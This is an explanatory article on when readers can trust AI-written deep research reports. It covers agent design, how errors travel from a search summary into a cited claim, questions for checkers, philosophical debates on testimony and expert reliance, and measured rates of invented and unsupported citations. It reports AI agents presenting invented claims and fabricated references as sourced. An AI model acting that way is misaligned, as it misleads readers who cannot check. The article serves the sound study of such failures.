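# When to trust AI-written research reports that their readers cannot easily check

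## What an AI research report is and why its readers cannot easily check it

An AI research report is a long analytical text with citations, written wholly or largely by an AI system to answer a question. Someone might ask which treatments for a rare disease have good trials behind them, or how a tariff would affect an industry, and receive several thousand words with dozens of links. Most of these reports come from deep research agents, which are AI systems that plan an investigation, search the web, read sources and write up the findings with citations. People usually ask for a report because they lack the time or training to do the research themselves, so deciding whether to rely on it unchecked is a practical problem for them.

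The reports can be very long. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave sixteen systems the same 144 questions. Perplexity's agent averaged 8,987 words per report, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research 5,298 and Claude Opus 5 5,273, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only 1,523.

By 2026 these were ordinary products. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that every major provider of language models offers a "deep research" mode, and lists court sanctions and a withdrawn conference paper among the harms that AI-invented references have already done. Scientists use the agents to review literature. When *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) examined Asta, a research assistant that the Allen Institute for AI launched in August 2025, the tool's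 public citation data already covered 113,000 queries. Businesses are interested too. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, says that millions of people encounter AI-generated citations every day.

### How an agent makes a report

*Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (Câmara, Slot and Zavrel, 2026) describes a fairly typical design from the company Zeta Alpha, in which several language models divide the work.

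1. An orchestrator turns the user's question into a plan, which is a list of tasks. Each task has a search query and a short description of what to look for.
2. The system runs the searches, and several readers go through the retrieved documents in parallel. They extract the passages that bear on the task and tag each one with an identifier for the web address it came from.
3. An aggregator merges the passages for each task into a mini-report. It removes duplicates, discards weak evidence, and reconciles conflicts or flags them.
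4. The orchestrator compares the mini-reports with the plan. It then issues new tasks or, once it has enough material or has used up its computing budget, calls the writer.
5. The writer combines the mini-reports into one long text and converts the identifiers into a list of references.

The writer in this design deliberately works from the mini-reports rather than the web pages, because no model could attend well to hundreds of full documents at once. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic's engineers wrote, "The essence of search is compression." Asta, for example, collects up to 256 text snippets and 20 abstracts but keeps only the 50 most relevant passages. It then picks quotations from those passages and sorts them into sections. The user gets a report with about 75 in-text citations two to four minutes after asking the question.

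Systems also differ in when they attach citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) distinguishes models that write text and citations together from those that finish a draft first and then add or check citations. Anthropic's Research feature has a separate citation agent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Either way, the cited source may not be where the sentence came from. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) reports a controlled test in which four words were pasted into a passage otherwise unrelated to the claim. The model cited that passage in about 11% of cases.

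### One claim, from web page to final sentence

A report is made up of claims, statements that can each be true or false on their own. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, logged every step taken by three open-source agents and traced individual claims back through those steps. One claim, from a report by Nvidia's AI-Q agent, was about the US Space Force, which had set up an office to coordinate its work in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon.

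The agent's search tool returned a summary of the pages it had found. According to the summary, the office would make sure that tracking data reached NASA, allied countries and civilian users, and a recent engine test had confirmed that the data would go into joint databases. None of the pages contained those commitments. A second model restated the data-sharing commitment in research notes based on the summary and attached the web addresses that had come with it. The orchestrator then wrote the final sentence, in which the Space Force has "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA is space situational awareness), followed by links to three real articles about the right office and the right engine test.

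Only the first step went wrong. The two later models accurately repeated what they received, so someone who inspected either one alone would find no fault. A reader who clicks the links finds real news stories on the subject, and has to read all three to learn that the plan isn't in any of them.

Claims can change at other points too. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, found that an agent may silently drop one of the user's conditions as early as the planning stage, such as "full-time" in a search for full-time jobs. They also found agents that retrieved useful evidence but did not use it, and agents that based later searches on an earlier mistake. In the traces of Hirsch and colleagues, a research note contained an invented procedure for a Google cloud service, including commands that do not exist. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague phrase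 about "scheduled bounds", which made the invention harder to spot. Another note correctly cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, but the orchestrator dropped the citation. Condensing a single document was the safest kind of step, and merging several was much riskier.

### Six questions a checker can ask

"Is this report right?" is too large a question to check, but readers can split it into smaller ones. The first three below correspond to the tests that Onweller and colleagues ran. They are roughly in order of the effort they take.

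1. Does the source exist? A fabricated citation refers to a work, page or quotation that does not. For web addresses a short program can do most of the work. The one that Rao and colleagues released requests the page and, if the page is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. A page with an archived copy has gone offline; one without has probably never existed.

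2. Is the source on the topic? The title and opening paragraphs usually settle this.

3. Does the source support the claim? An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not contain what the report attributes to it. Here the checker has to find the right passage and compare the details. One research note in the AI-Q traces put PwC's investment in AI at $1 billion, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release that gives the first figure and not the second. Leading models do much worse on this question than on the two before it, as Onweller and colleagues found. Many claims also carry no citation marker of their own, because the supporting reference stands a few sentences or even a section earlier. *DEER* (2025) includes a method for tracing such claims back to it, since a checker who looks only at cited sentences will skip them.

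4. Are the sources good and representative? Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, separate support by a text from support by scientific consensus: a cited paper can back a claim perfectly and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. To answer, the checker has to know the literature that the report does not cite.

5. Does the conclusion follow? The most valuable part of a report is often its synthesis, the weighing and combining of sources into a conclusion that none of them states alone. For the same reason there is no link to click. The *DeepFact* list of typical errors includes reversing cause and effect, stretching a finding to a field where nobody tested it, and dropping a qualifier. A report can do any of these with premises that are all true.

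6. Does the stated confidence fit the evidence? A report may present a guess as settled, or bury a well-established fact under "some studies suggest".

The fourth question deserves more attention than it usually gets, because there is evidence that agents choose their sources unevenly. Zhan and colleagues found that agents favour what they retrieve early and what many pages repeat, even when rarer material is equally relevant. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa put the same ten questions to Asta twice, four days apart, and the lists of cited works differed notably. Reports also leave things out. For *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues used chains of linked Wikipedia articles to list the knowledge they expected in each report, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, scored 57 out of 100 for coverage. This measure is debatable, since a good author deliberately omits a great deal. Still, checking every citation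 in those reports would not have revealed what was missing.

The sixth question has a technical name. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the claims that a system gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be true. In symbols, a system is calibrated if

P(claim is true | stated confidence = p) = p

for every level p that it uses. Suppose a report marks 50 claims as 80% likely. If 40 of them prove true, the report is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, the true rate is 60% and the report is overconfident. Calibration is a different thing from knowledge. A system that gives 50% to every one of a hundred statements, half of them true, is perfectly calibrated and no help at all. It is also a property of many claims together, so one false claim at 80% proves nothing, and a checker needs a good number of claims with known answers before the word applies.

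### Four obstacles

The most obvious obstacle is time. If a report has 150 cited claims and a checker needs ten minutes for each, the work takes 25 hours and answers only the first three questions. Both numbers are invented for illustration, but they are plausible. Rao and colleagues counted an average of 113 web addresses per report from Google's 2025 deep research agent and 41 from OpenAI's 2025 agent, and one address often supports several claims. The graduate students who helped Hirsch and colleagues took about ten minutes to compare one sentence with the agent's notes, and they did not have to open any web pages. At that rate, the 75 citations that Asta produces in a few minutes would take twelve and a half hours to check. Hard claims can take far longer. Some took hours each in a pilot for *DeepFact*, and the checkers' attention faded during the session.

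Even with more time, readers would need expertise in the report's specific subject. In the same pilot, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and made more errors on a report about how such models retrieve documents, though outsiders would call both subjects the same field. For the main *DeepFact* study, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists, let each of them propose six research questions, and had them check the three resulting reports they felt surest about. Among the claims, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be correct or incorrect, and four in five of these contained an error planted to test the specialists. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The mix of correct and incorrect claims was artificial, so this figure doesn't predict how they would do on an ordinary report. But they had the right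 training, worked on their own subject, and had to pass the hidden tests to receive full pay, while a minister or a company director has none of those advantages.

Even experts can have trouble getting access to the sources. Many academic papers are behind paywalls, and publishers' sites often block automated checkers. In one test by Rao and colleagues, sites blocked the program's requests for between 7% and 17% of the cited addresses, depending on the model, although nearly all of those pages were live. The agent may not have seen the full paper either. Asta searches the abstracts of about 108 million papers but the full text of only about 12 million. Some references can't be followed by anyone outside the system. Hirsch and colleagues found final reports from one agent, MS-Agent, that cited its own internal notes by code numbers it was supposed to have replaced with web addresses. Readers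 also usually have no log of what the agent read and rejected. Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct the steps of commercial agents from what the agents' web pages displayed, and Grok's page showed no planning.

The last obstacle would remain even for an expert with unlimited time and access to the literature, because for many of the questions people put to these systems, no later event shows whether the report was right. A weather forecast can be compared with the next day's weather, but no outcome may ever settle why productivity slowed or which of two school reforms a country should adopt. A government that follows a report's advice on school reform sees what happens under the reform it chose, but not what would have happened under the other. Checking against the literature helps only where the literature covers the question, and Huang and colleagues concede that their *DeepFact* verification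 system cannot run new experiments where published work is missing or conflicting. So a system builds up no record of how often it was right on questions like these, and a reader who wants one has to rely on its record on other kinds of questions, where the answers became known.

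## Five views on when an unchecked report deserves trust

Long before machines could write reports, philosophers argued about when laypeople may believe an expert whose work they cannot check. AI research reports have revived the question, and the answers fall into five groups.

1. Human checking: an accountable person checks the claims before anyone uses the report.
2. Expert-style reliance: readers rely on the report as they would on a human expert, without checking its claims.
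3. AI checking: readers rely on the report once other AI systems have checked it.
4. Stated confidence: readers rely on each claim as far as the model's own stated uncertainty allows.
5. Exclusion: organisations keep such reports out of decisions where nobody can check them.

Most of the philosophers below defend a premise that one of these policies needs, and leave the policy itself to others.

### Human checking

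When a doctor or a civil servant tells someone a fact, the listener can ask for her reasons, and she has something to lose if the claim turns out to be careless. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine cannot assert anything because it lacks this accountability. Their first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a person who asserts something commits to defending it and to behaving as if it were true. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a toy and running, so the words don't amount to a claim about a fire. Their second premise, on which they find near-consensus in AI ethics, is that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does. If both premises are right, a machine's output by itself gives nobody a reason to believe anything. It becomes a reason once a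 person vouches for it, which means accepting the duty to answer for it when others object.

The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* similarly argues that anyone who publicly asserts something should stake some reputation on it. This also has a practical benefit, because someone whose name is on a report has a motive to find its mistakes before anyone else does.

Strictly, the argument requires only that a person answer for the report, not that anyone check every claim. Sparrow and Flenady themselves allow that it may be enough if someone with a record of sound judgment has watched the machine over time and found it reliable. Supporters of claim-by-claim checking need a further premise, which the same paper provides, that answering a challenge with "the machine said so" is an excuse and not a justification. A person who has read the sources can give a better answer. If she hasn't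 read them, her signature only settles whom to blame, and Sparrow and Flenady think it can be unjust to blame people for claims they had no means of verifying. An official who has until Friday to sign off 150 claims is in roughly that position.

### Expert-style reliance: Hardwig's argument

Almost nobody treats human experts this way. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding, and that relativity physics is correct, even though he had struggled with freshman calculus. He argues that such beliefs can be rational.

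Suppose expert A has evidence for a claim and layperson B has none, but B has good reason to think A has carried out the inquiry that would produce the evidence. Hardwig argues that B's belief in the claim is then rational, even if B could never do the inquiry, judge its quality or follow an explanation of it. He thinks it would be absurd to call the belief irrational. In a complex society, most questions have far more relevant evidence than any one person can master, so if beliefs like B's were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

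In his view, the usual advice to think for yourself makes things worse, because someone who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient whose doctors disagree has a real problem, but he won't solve it by reading up on his illness and diagnosing himself.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed it spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. So either people can know things without having the evidence themselves, or only the group as a whole has the knowledge.

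All this fits the reader of an AI research report fairly well. It also weakens the contrast between checked and unchecked reports, because Hardwig points out that most footnotes are appeals to authority. A checker who opens a cited paper and finds the claim there is still trusting the paper's authors.

But the argument supports trust only when B has good reasons to think that A did the work. A layperson may also refuse to defer if the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to her than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly. When even the best experts disagree, she has to suspend judgment or choose on grounds that are not rational.

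AI reports have the most trouble meeting the condition that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Hirsch and colleagues traced the chain for the Space Force claim to a search summary with no evidence behind it, although from the outside the chain looked like an ordinary chain of experts.

Hardwig argues that a person's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the expert's claim. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* argues that good reasons for trusting the expert are evidence for the claim too. On either view, a reader needs to know what such reasons look like.

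### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks laypeople need not trust experts as blindly as Hardwig suggests. He asks how a novice could choose between two experts who contradict each other, and lists five kinds of evidence she might have without becoming an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, argues that people now face the same choice among AI "pseudoexperts". Track record is the kind of evidence that best carries over to AI. Agreement and outside appraisal carry over under certain conditions, evidence of bias is useful mainly as a warning, and the quality of the argument is hardly useful at all.

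Even when the experts are human, a novice usually can't judge an argument's premises or how well they support the conclusion. But she can watch how the experts answer each other. If one rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, smooth delivery, because a well-coached witness can have that without the knowledge. AI systems write fluently about everything, so polish in a report is almost no evidence that its content is right. Having two systems criticise each other's reports might restore some of the evidence that a debate between experts provides. A reader can still check the parts that need no expertise, such as whether the percentages add up.

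Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent, and Goldman shows this with a short calculation. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y stand for two sources endorsing it. A reader who learns of both endorsements should multiply the odds on H by

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket measures how strongly X's endorsement alone supports the claim, and the second measures how much support Y's endorsement adds. Y's endorsement adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted follower agrees every time, so the second bracket equals 1, and such followers add no support, however many there are.

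An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose a system endorses 90% of the true claims in a field and 30% of the false ones. Its endorsement triples the odds that a claim is true, which raises a 50% probability to 75%. If a second system has the same rates and is fully independent of the first, its endorsement raises the probability to 90%. But if the second system endorses 95% of the true claims that the first endorsed and 80% of the false ones, its agreement raises the probability only to 78%. Different language models learn from much of the same text, and two agents given the same question may well retrieve the same pages, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

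Outside appraisal includes degrees, licences and the opinions of other experts. The closest equivalents for AI are test scores, independent evaluations and reviews by specialists. These are useful, but they are weaker evidence than a medical licence. Examiners have long experience of what else people who pass the exam can usually do, and much less experience of this with AI systems. A provider can also replace the model without renaming the product.

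To show how interests can bias research, Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI system earns no fee, but its provider wants satisfied customers, and the people who wrote its sources have interests of their own. Goldman also warns that consulting more experts in a field won't reveal a bias the whole field shares. Likewise, if most AI models acquire the same bias in training, comparing their reports won't reveal it.

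Goldman calls an expert's track record perhaps the novice's best source of evidence. Novices can use it, even though they have no view on the subject and so seem unable to judge the expert's past answers, because questions can become easier to answer with time. In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a car runs again after a repair. An expert's success is unlikely to be luck when there were many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands.

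An AI system's track record is easier to measure than a human expert's. Testers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and count how many it gets right, whereas a juror can't look up how often an expert witness has been right. Those who favor trusting AI reports the way people trust experts still have to show that good test results carry over to questions that no later event will settle.

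A more modest version of this view uses Goldman's distinction between a field's primary questions, such as whether a school reform works, and secondary questions about what the evidence is and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense. A minister could rely on a report for what the trials found and who disputes them, and set its recommendation aside. This version is easier to defend because the literature does contain the answers to secondary questions.

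### Is an AI report testimony?

Hardwig and Goldman were writing about people, but many philosophers deny that an AI system's output is testimony at all, in the sense of one speaker telling another that something is so. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. In Goldman's example of such a reason, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes shut hears someone describe the passing traffic, then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. If an AI report is not testimony, this permission to believe may not apply, and the reader would then need evidence that the report is reliable before believing any of it.

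Those who deny that AI output is testimony give different reasons. Sparrow and Flenady borrow another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a sensor, but the parrot has made no claim that it could defend or draw conclusions from. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an output is an assertion only if it has the function of describing the world and the people who deal with the speaker can sanction the speaker. They accept that a model may meet the first requirement after fine-tuning (further training) for correctness or for staying close to its sources, but they argue that it still fails the second. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) concludes that present-day models cannot make assertions because they lack the ability to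 pass on knowledge as successful human assertions do.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes a middle position. Models learn from a vast record of people telling each other things, so their output carries traces of that practice, but a model does not have the standing of a speaker. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than the identity of sources, the origin of a statement or its exact wording. If so, a model working from memory is weakest at citations and quotations. Search tools exist partly to make up for this.

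On the other side, Petruzella (2025) observes that people already treat AI outputs as testimony in many areas by challenging them, citing them and accepting corrections from them. His own subject is what AI systems say about their inner states, and he thinks people are inconsistent when they dismiss it. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes a third category, "technology-based" belief, for beliefs that people acquire from chatbots, because these resemble neither beliefs acquired from a person nor readings from an instrument. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman argues that accepted theories of testimony exclude machines because of assumptions that philosophers made with human speakers in mind.

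This dispute matters less to the practical question than its length suggests. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* notes that whether a speaker can assert something is a separate question from what a listener needs in order to believe it. People learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it asserts nothing. Anyone who would demand evidence that a human stranger is reliable can demand the same evidence about a machine. Sparrow and Flenady reply that trust in instruments rests on the people who vouch for them. That may be true, but those people base their judgment on tests.

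The point about sanctions matters more. When a report is false, customers may leave and the provider may retrain the model, but only if somebody discovers the error. These consequences are therefore of little help with claims that nobody can check. When a company or ministry issues the text under its own name, it can at least be sanctioned. Butlin and Viebahn discuss such cases as "proxy assertions", which an AI system generates on behalf of people.

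### Are models indifferent to truth?

A human expert's word is also worth something because she is usually trying to get things right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that chatbots are not. On their account, chatbot output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech whose producer doesn't care whether it is true, even when the answer is correct. A language model produces likely continuations of a text. True sentences are often likely, so much of the output is true, but only as a by-product. If the model has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and if it has some, they aim at sounding like a normal speaker. Hicks and colleagues call the output "soft bullshit" when there is no intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to, and "hard bullshit" when there is. They are sure that chatbots produce the soft kind and more tentative about the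 hard kind. Fisher (2024) sets out their argument and responds to it.

Fisher thinks they are broadly right but have described the problem badly. Indifference sounds like a state of mind, and the wind has no mind with which to be indifferent to truth when it seems to go "shhh" in the trees. She proposes a test that doesn't require a mind: a system bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Models can do this, but developers can add safeguards to prevent it. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. A month later the same prompt produced the answer that no such incident was on record. One prompt is weak evidence, and Fisher doesn't know what had changed. Still, under her definition each system has to be judged separately. A deep research agent that compares its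 draft with its sources does some assessment, although the agent in the Space Force case passed on the summary without doing any.

Others locate the problem in training. Developers commonly adjust models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this method rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, and leaves "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". That is an overstatement, because raters mark down errors they notice, and developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems where a program can check the answer. But the criticism still applies where raters can't tell a true answer from a plausible one, such as in the synthesis in a policy report.

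*Machine Bullshit* (2025) tries to measure how indifferent a model is to truth with a "Bullshit Index". The paper also covers partial truths and weasel words, which are hard for a checker to catch because every citation may be correct. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, objects to blanket moral judgments and wants memorable names for specific kinds of bad output. This seems right for anyone checking a report, since they can't know where to look from the word "bullshit" alone.

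People can rely on an indifferent source, such as the thermometer, but its indifference matters most outside the range they have tested. An honest expert works just as hard on a question that nobody will check, and her clients count on that. Unless training has given a model some equivalent of that motive, the reader has only the test results and a guess about how far those results apply.

### AI checking

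A reader who doesn't have time to check a report can use software instead, such as Rao and colleagues' link checker or the *DeepFact* system. Neither requires the reader to be an expert, and fatigue doesn't affect software over a long session.

The standard objection, from Hardwig, is that asking other experts about an expert refines a layperson's dependence but doesn't end it, so the reader now has to trust the checker. Supporters can reply that checkers are unusually easy to test. Researchers can give a checker a track record by planting errors in a report and counting how many it finds.

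A checker also has to be independent in the sense of Goldman's calculation, meaning it must tend to reject the false claims that the first system accepted. Goldman says an expert can be independent either by reaching the conclusion separately or by listening to another expert's reasons, looking for objections the other missed, and agreeing only if those objections fail. A checker that opened the three Space Force articles would be doing the second, possibly even if the same model had written the report. A checker that saw only the agent's notes would have found the claim there and approved it. So what a checker reads may matter more than how many checkers there are. Checking is again weakest for the synthesis, where the checker may make the same errors of judgment as the author.

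### Stated confidence

Checking treats claims as things to pass or fail. People who make decisions can often do more with a probability. Suppose that acting on a claim brings a gain b if it is true and a loss c if it is false. Acting pays on average when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, that is, when p > c / (b + c)

where p is the probability that the claim is true. A hospital manager who stands to gain 1 unit or lose 9 should act only above 90%. If the gain and the loss are equal, anything above 50% will do. A report with calibrated probabilities would let each reader apply her own threshold without opening a single source. It would also show her where to spend the little time she has for checking, namely on claims near the threshold.

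Abstention also fits this view. In Fisher's example, ChatGPT's second answer about John Major was more useful than its first because it did not supply a story. For Hardwig, a layperson should suspend judgment when the best experts are divided, so a report stating that they are divided gives her what she needs.

The obvious weakness is that the same system produces both the claim and the probability, so a reader who doubts the claim has no immediate reason to accept the probability. She first needs evidence that the system is calibrated on questions with known answers. The calculation also assumes that she can put numbers on the gain and the loss, which is hard for a treatment and harder for a school reform.

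### Exclusion

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) comes closest to giving a philosophical basis for excluding reports that readers cannot check. Its framework for high-stakes work starts from what makes human testimony trustworthy: competence, and attention to the needs of the people who depend on the speaker. One of its conditions is "epistemic access", the user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. A report that its readers cannot evaluate in practice fails this condition, even if it is accurate.

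Accuracy is not enough here, partly because other people have to live with the decision. A family that loses a benefit because of a report should be able to dispute the reasoning, and it can't if the officials couldn't follow it. Errors that nobody can detect also go uncorrected, and a popular system may repeat the same error for every government that asks. Sparrow and Flenady also worry about fairness, because either nobody is responsible for the output or someone is held responsible for claims she could not verify.

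The best objection to excluding the report comes from Hardwig's argument. An official without the report must still decide, and she may do worse by relying on her own quick reading. If she turns to a human consultant instead, she probably can't check that report either, so supporters of exclusion have to explain why it is acceptable. They can point to the consultant's reputation, licence and legal liability. Those are reasons to think the consultant is careful, but a skeptic may ask how much they improve accuracy. A softer rule avoids some of these problems. Officials could use the report to find sources and arguments, and base the decision only on what they have then confirmed.

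### Combinations and disagreements

Several of these views work better together. Sparrow and Flenady combine human accountability with reliance on a track record, since their responsible person may vouch for a system she has seen perform well. AI checking and stated confidence can both reduce the work people must do. For example, a ministry might have one program test the links and another compare each claim with its source. Staff could then read the ten claims on which the recommendation depends, and an official could sign the result. Exclusion can be the fallback for reports that fail this procedure or cannot go through it.

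Two pairs of views do conflict. Someone who insists that a person check every claim cannot also accept reliance without checking. Expert-style reliance is meant for readers who have no way to check, which is exactly when exclusion forbids it. Philosophy alone won't settle these conflicts, because the two sides also expect different answers to several factual questions.

1. How often do reports invent references, or cite real sources that don't support the claim? The rarer this is, the harder it is to justify the cost of checking every claim by hand.
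2. How often is a report shallow, one-sided or too sure of itself although its citations are in order? Checking links and passages won't catch that, whoever does it.
3. Does success on questions with known answers carry over to questions without them? Expert-style reliance depends on this more than on anything else.
4. Do readers notice errors when they have the report in front of them? If even specialists miss most of them, a human signature means less than it seems to.
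5. What happens in organisations that require someone to check? A rule may exist on paper only.
6. How much checking is enough, what does it cost, and do busy people actually do it?
7. Do AI checkers catch the errors of AI authors, or do they tend to make the same ones?
8. Can developers train models to state their confidence accurately, including on the open questions for which people most want a report?

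## Invented references and sources that do not support the claim

In reports built on web searches, citations to sources that do not support the claim are much more common than fabricated ones, and a bigger problem, although fabrication has received most of the public attention. Systems from 2025 invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited, and software can now find most of these. In a test of commercial models from late 2025 and early 2026, 23% to 61% of citations failed a check against the source. All these figures depend heavily on how the researchers counted.

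### Web addresses that never existed

Rao and colleagues used two sets of questions. The first, DeepResearch Bench, has 100 research tasks, and other researchers had already collected reports on them from 23 systems. These reports contain 53,090 web addresses, but the published results cover only ten systems and 23,269 addresses. The second, ExpertQA, has questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Three models with web search produced 168,021 addresses in their answers. When a page failed to open, the researchers counted its address as invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy.

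On DeepResearch Bench, the share of cited web addresses that were invented ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's deep research agent. The share for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per report and OpenAI's about 41, so a typical report from Google's agent contained around 15 invented addresses, and one from OpenAI's contained one or two. Both agents also cited real pages that had since disappeared (5.2% and 6.6% of addresses).

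Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of the web addresses they cite than models that run a single search, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the single-search average. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent could cite only pages it had visited, while Google's may have built addresses from patterns in the pages it had read, but they could not confirm this without access to either system.

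They describe their estimates as lower bounds, which seems too confident. A real page that the archive never saved counts as invented if it has gone offline or failed to respond when the program requested it. An invented address also doesn't prove that the source is invented, since a model could garble the address of a real page. The figures are good enough to distinguish a system at 3% from one at 13%, but probably not one at 3% from one at 5%.

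Among the ExpertQA addresses, 5.4% of those on business failed to open, compared with 11.4% of those on theology. In medicine, the rate was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rao and colleagues did not work out how many of these dead links were invented. They took the addresses from the data that the search tools returned, so the rates may depend more on how quickly pages vanish and how fresh each search index is than on what the models made up.

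### What a link checker can fix

The same researchers then let three models use their link checker while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. A model could test its links, drop the bad ones and look for replacements. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those results are impressive for 83 lines of code, but the "under 1%" figure leaves out some bad links. The detailed breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably invented. The checker also could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or limited its requests. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified addresses from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of unclassified addresses in the final answers were dead, roughly 2% to 5% of all links would still be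 dead or invented.

The tool also helps only if the model acts on its results. The small model GPT-5-nano called the checker and then proposed the same bad addresses again, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links did not work. The experiment also did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims, so a model that replaces a dead link with a working one may end up citing a page that does not support the claim.

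### Citing from memory

Models invent references mostly when they write them from memory. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave eleven models a set of bibliographic records and asked them to choose which to cite. At most 1.2% of any model's citations matched none of the records, and five of the eleven models made no such error.

Agents that search the literature can write surveys with few or no invented references. *BizSage* (2026) compared its own business research agent with other research agents by checking every citation in twenty literature surveys per system. That agent invented none of its 894 references, and two competitors invented five and two. However, about 40% of the real references from one of those competitors, InternAgent-1.5, came from unrelated fields, which a link checker would not detect.

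Models do far worse without search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that does not exist. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. The task may be harder than ordinary writing, because the original reference in 50 of the passages was fabricated, so some passages may have had no perfect answer.

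Models that named a real paper often got its details wrong, typically by giving the correct first author and making up the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21.3% of its references.

Other medical tests give very different rates. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that 7% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines were invented, and that fewer than half were correct in every detail. In neurocritical care, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* puts invented references at 27% for GPT and 50% for Grok. For older models, Rao and colleagues mention a 2023 study that found rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4. The rate depends heavily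 on the subject and the wording of the request, so no single figure describes AI in general.

The newest models have almost stopped inventing references in at least one field. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked 33 models to answer questions of Thai law from memory and checked every section they cited against the statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections, all of which exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of the 4,940 it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Small open models still did badly, and the worst invented 53% of the sections it cited.

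This doesn't contradict the biomedical results, because the tasks differ. Statutes have numbered sections, so a guess will often match a real one, whereas a guessed paper title almost never will. But a real section can still be the wrong one. When the best models had a search tool, only 39% to 61% of the sections they cited were ones the court had relied on. This is not an error rate, because some of the others may have been relevant law the court didn't need. Still, it shows that a reader learns little from the fact that a reference exists.

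### Real pages that do not support the sentence

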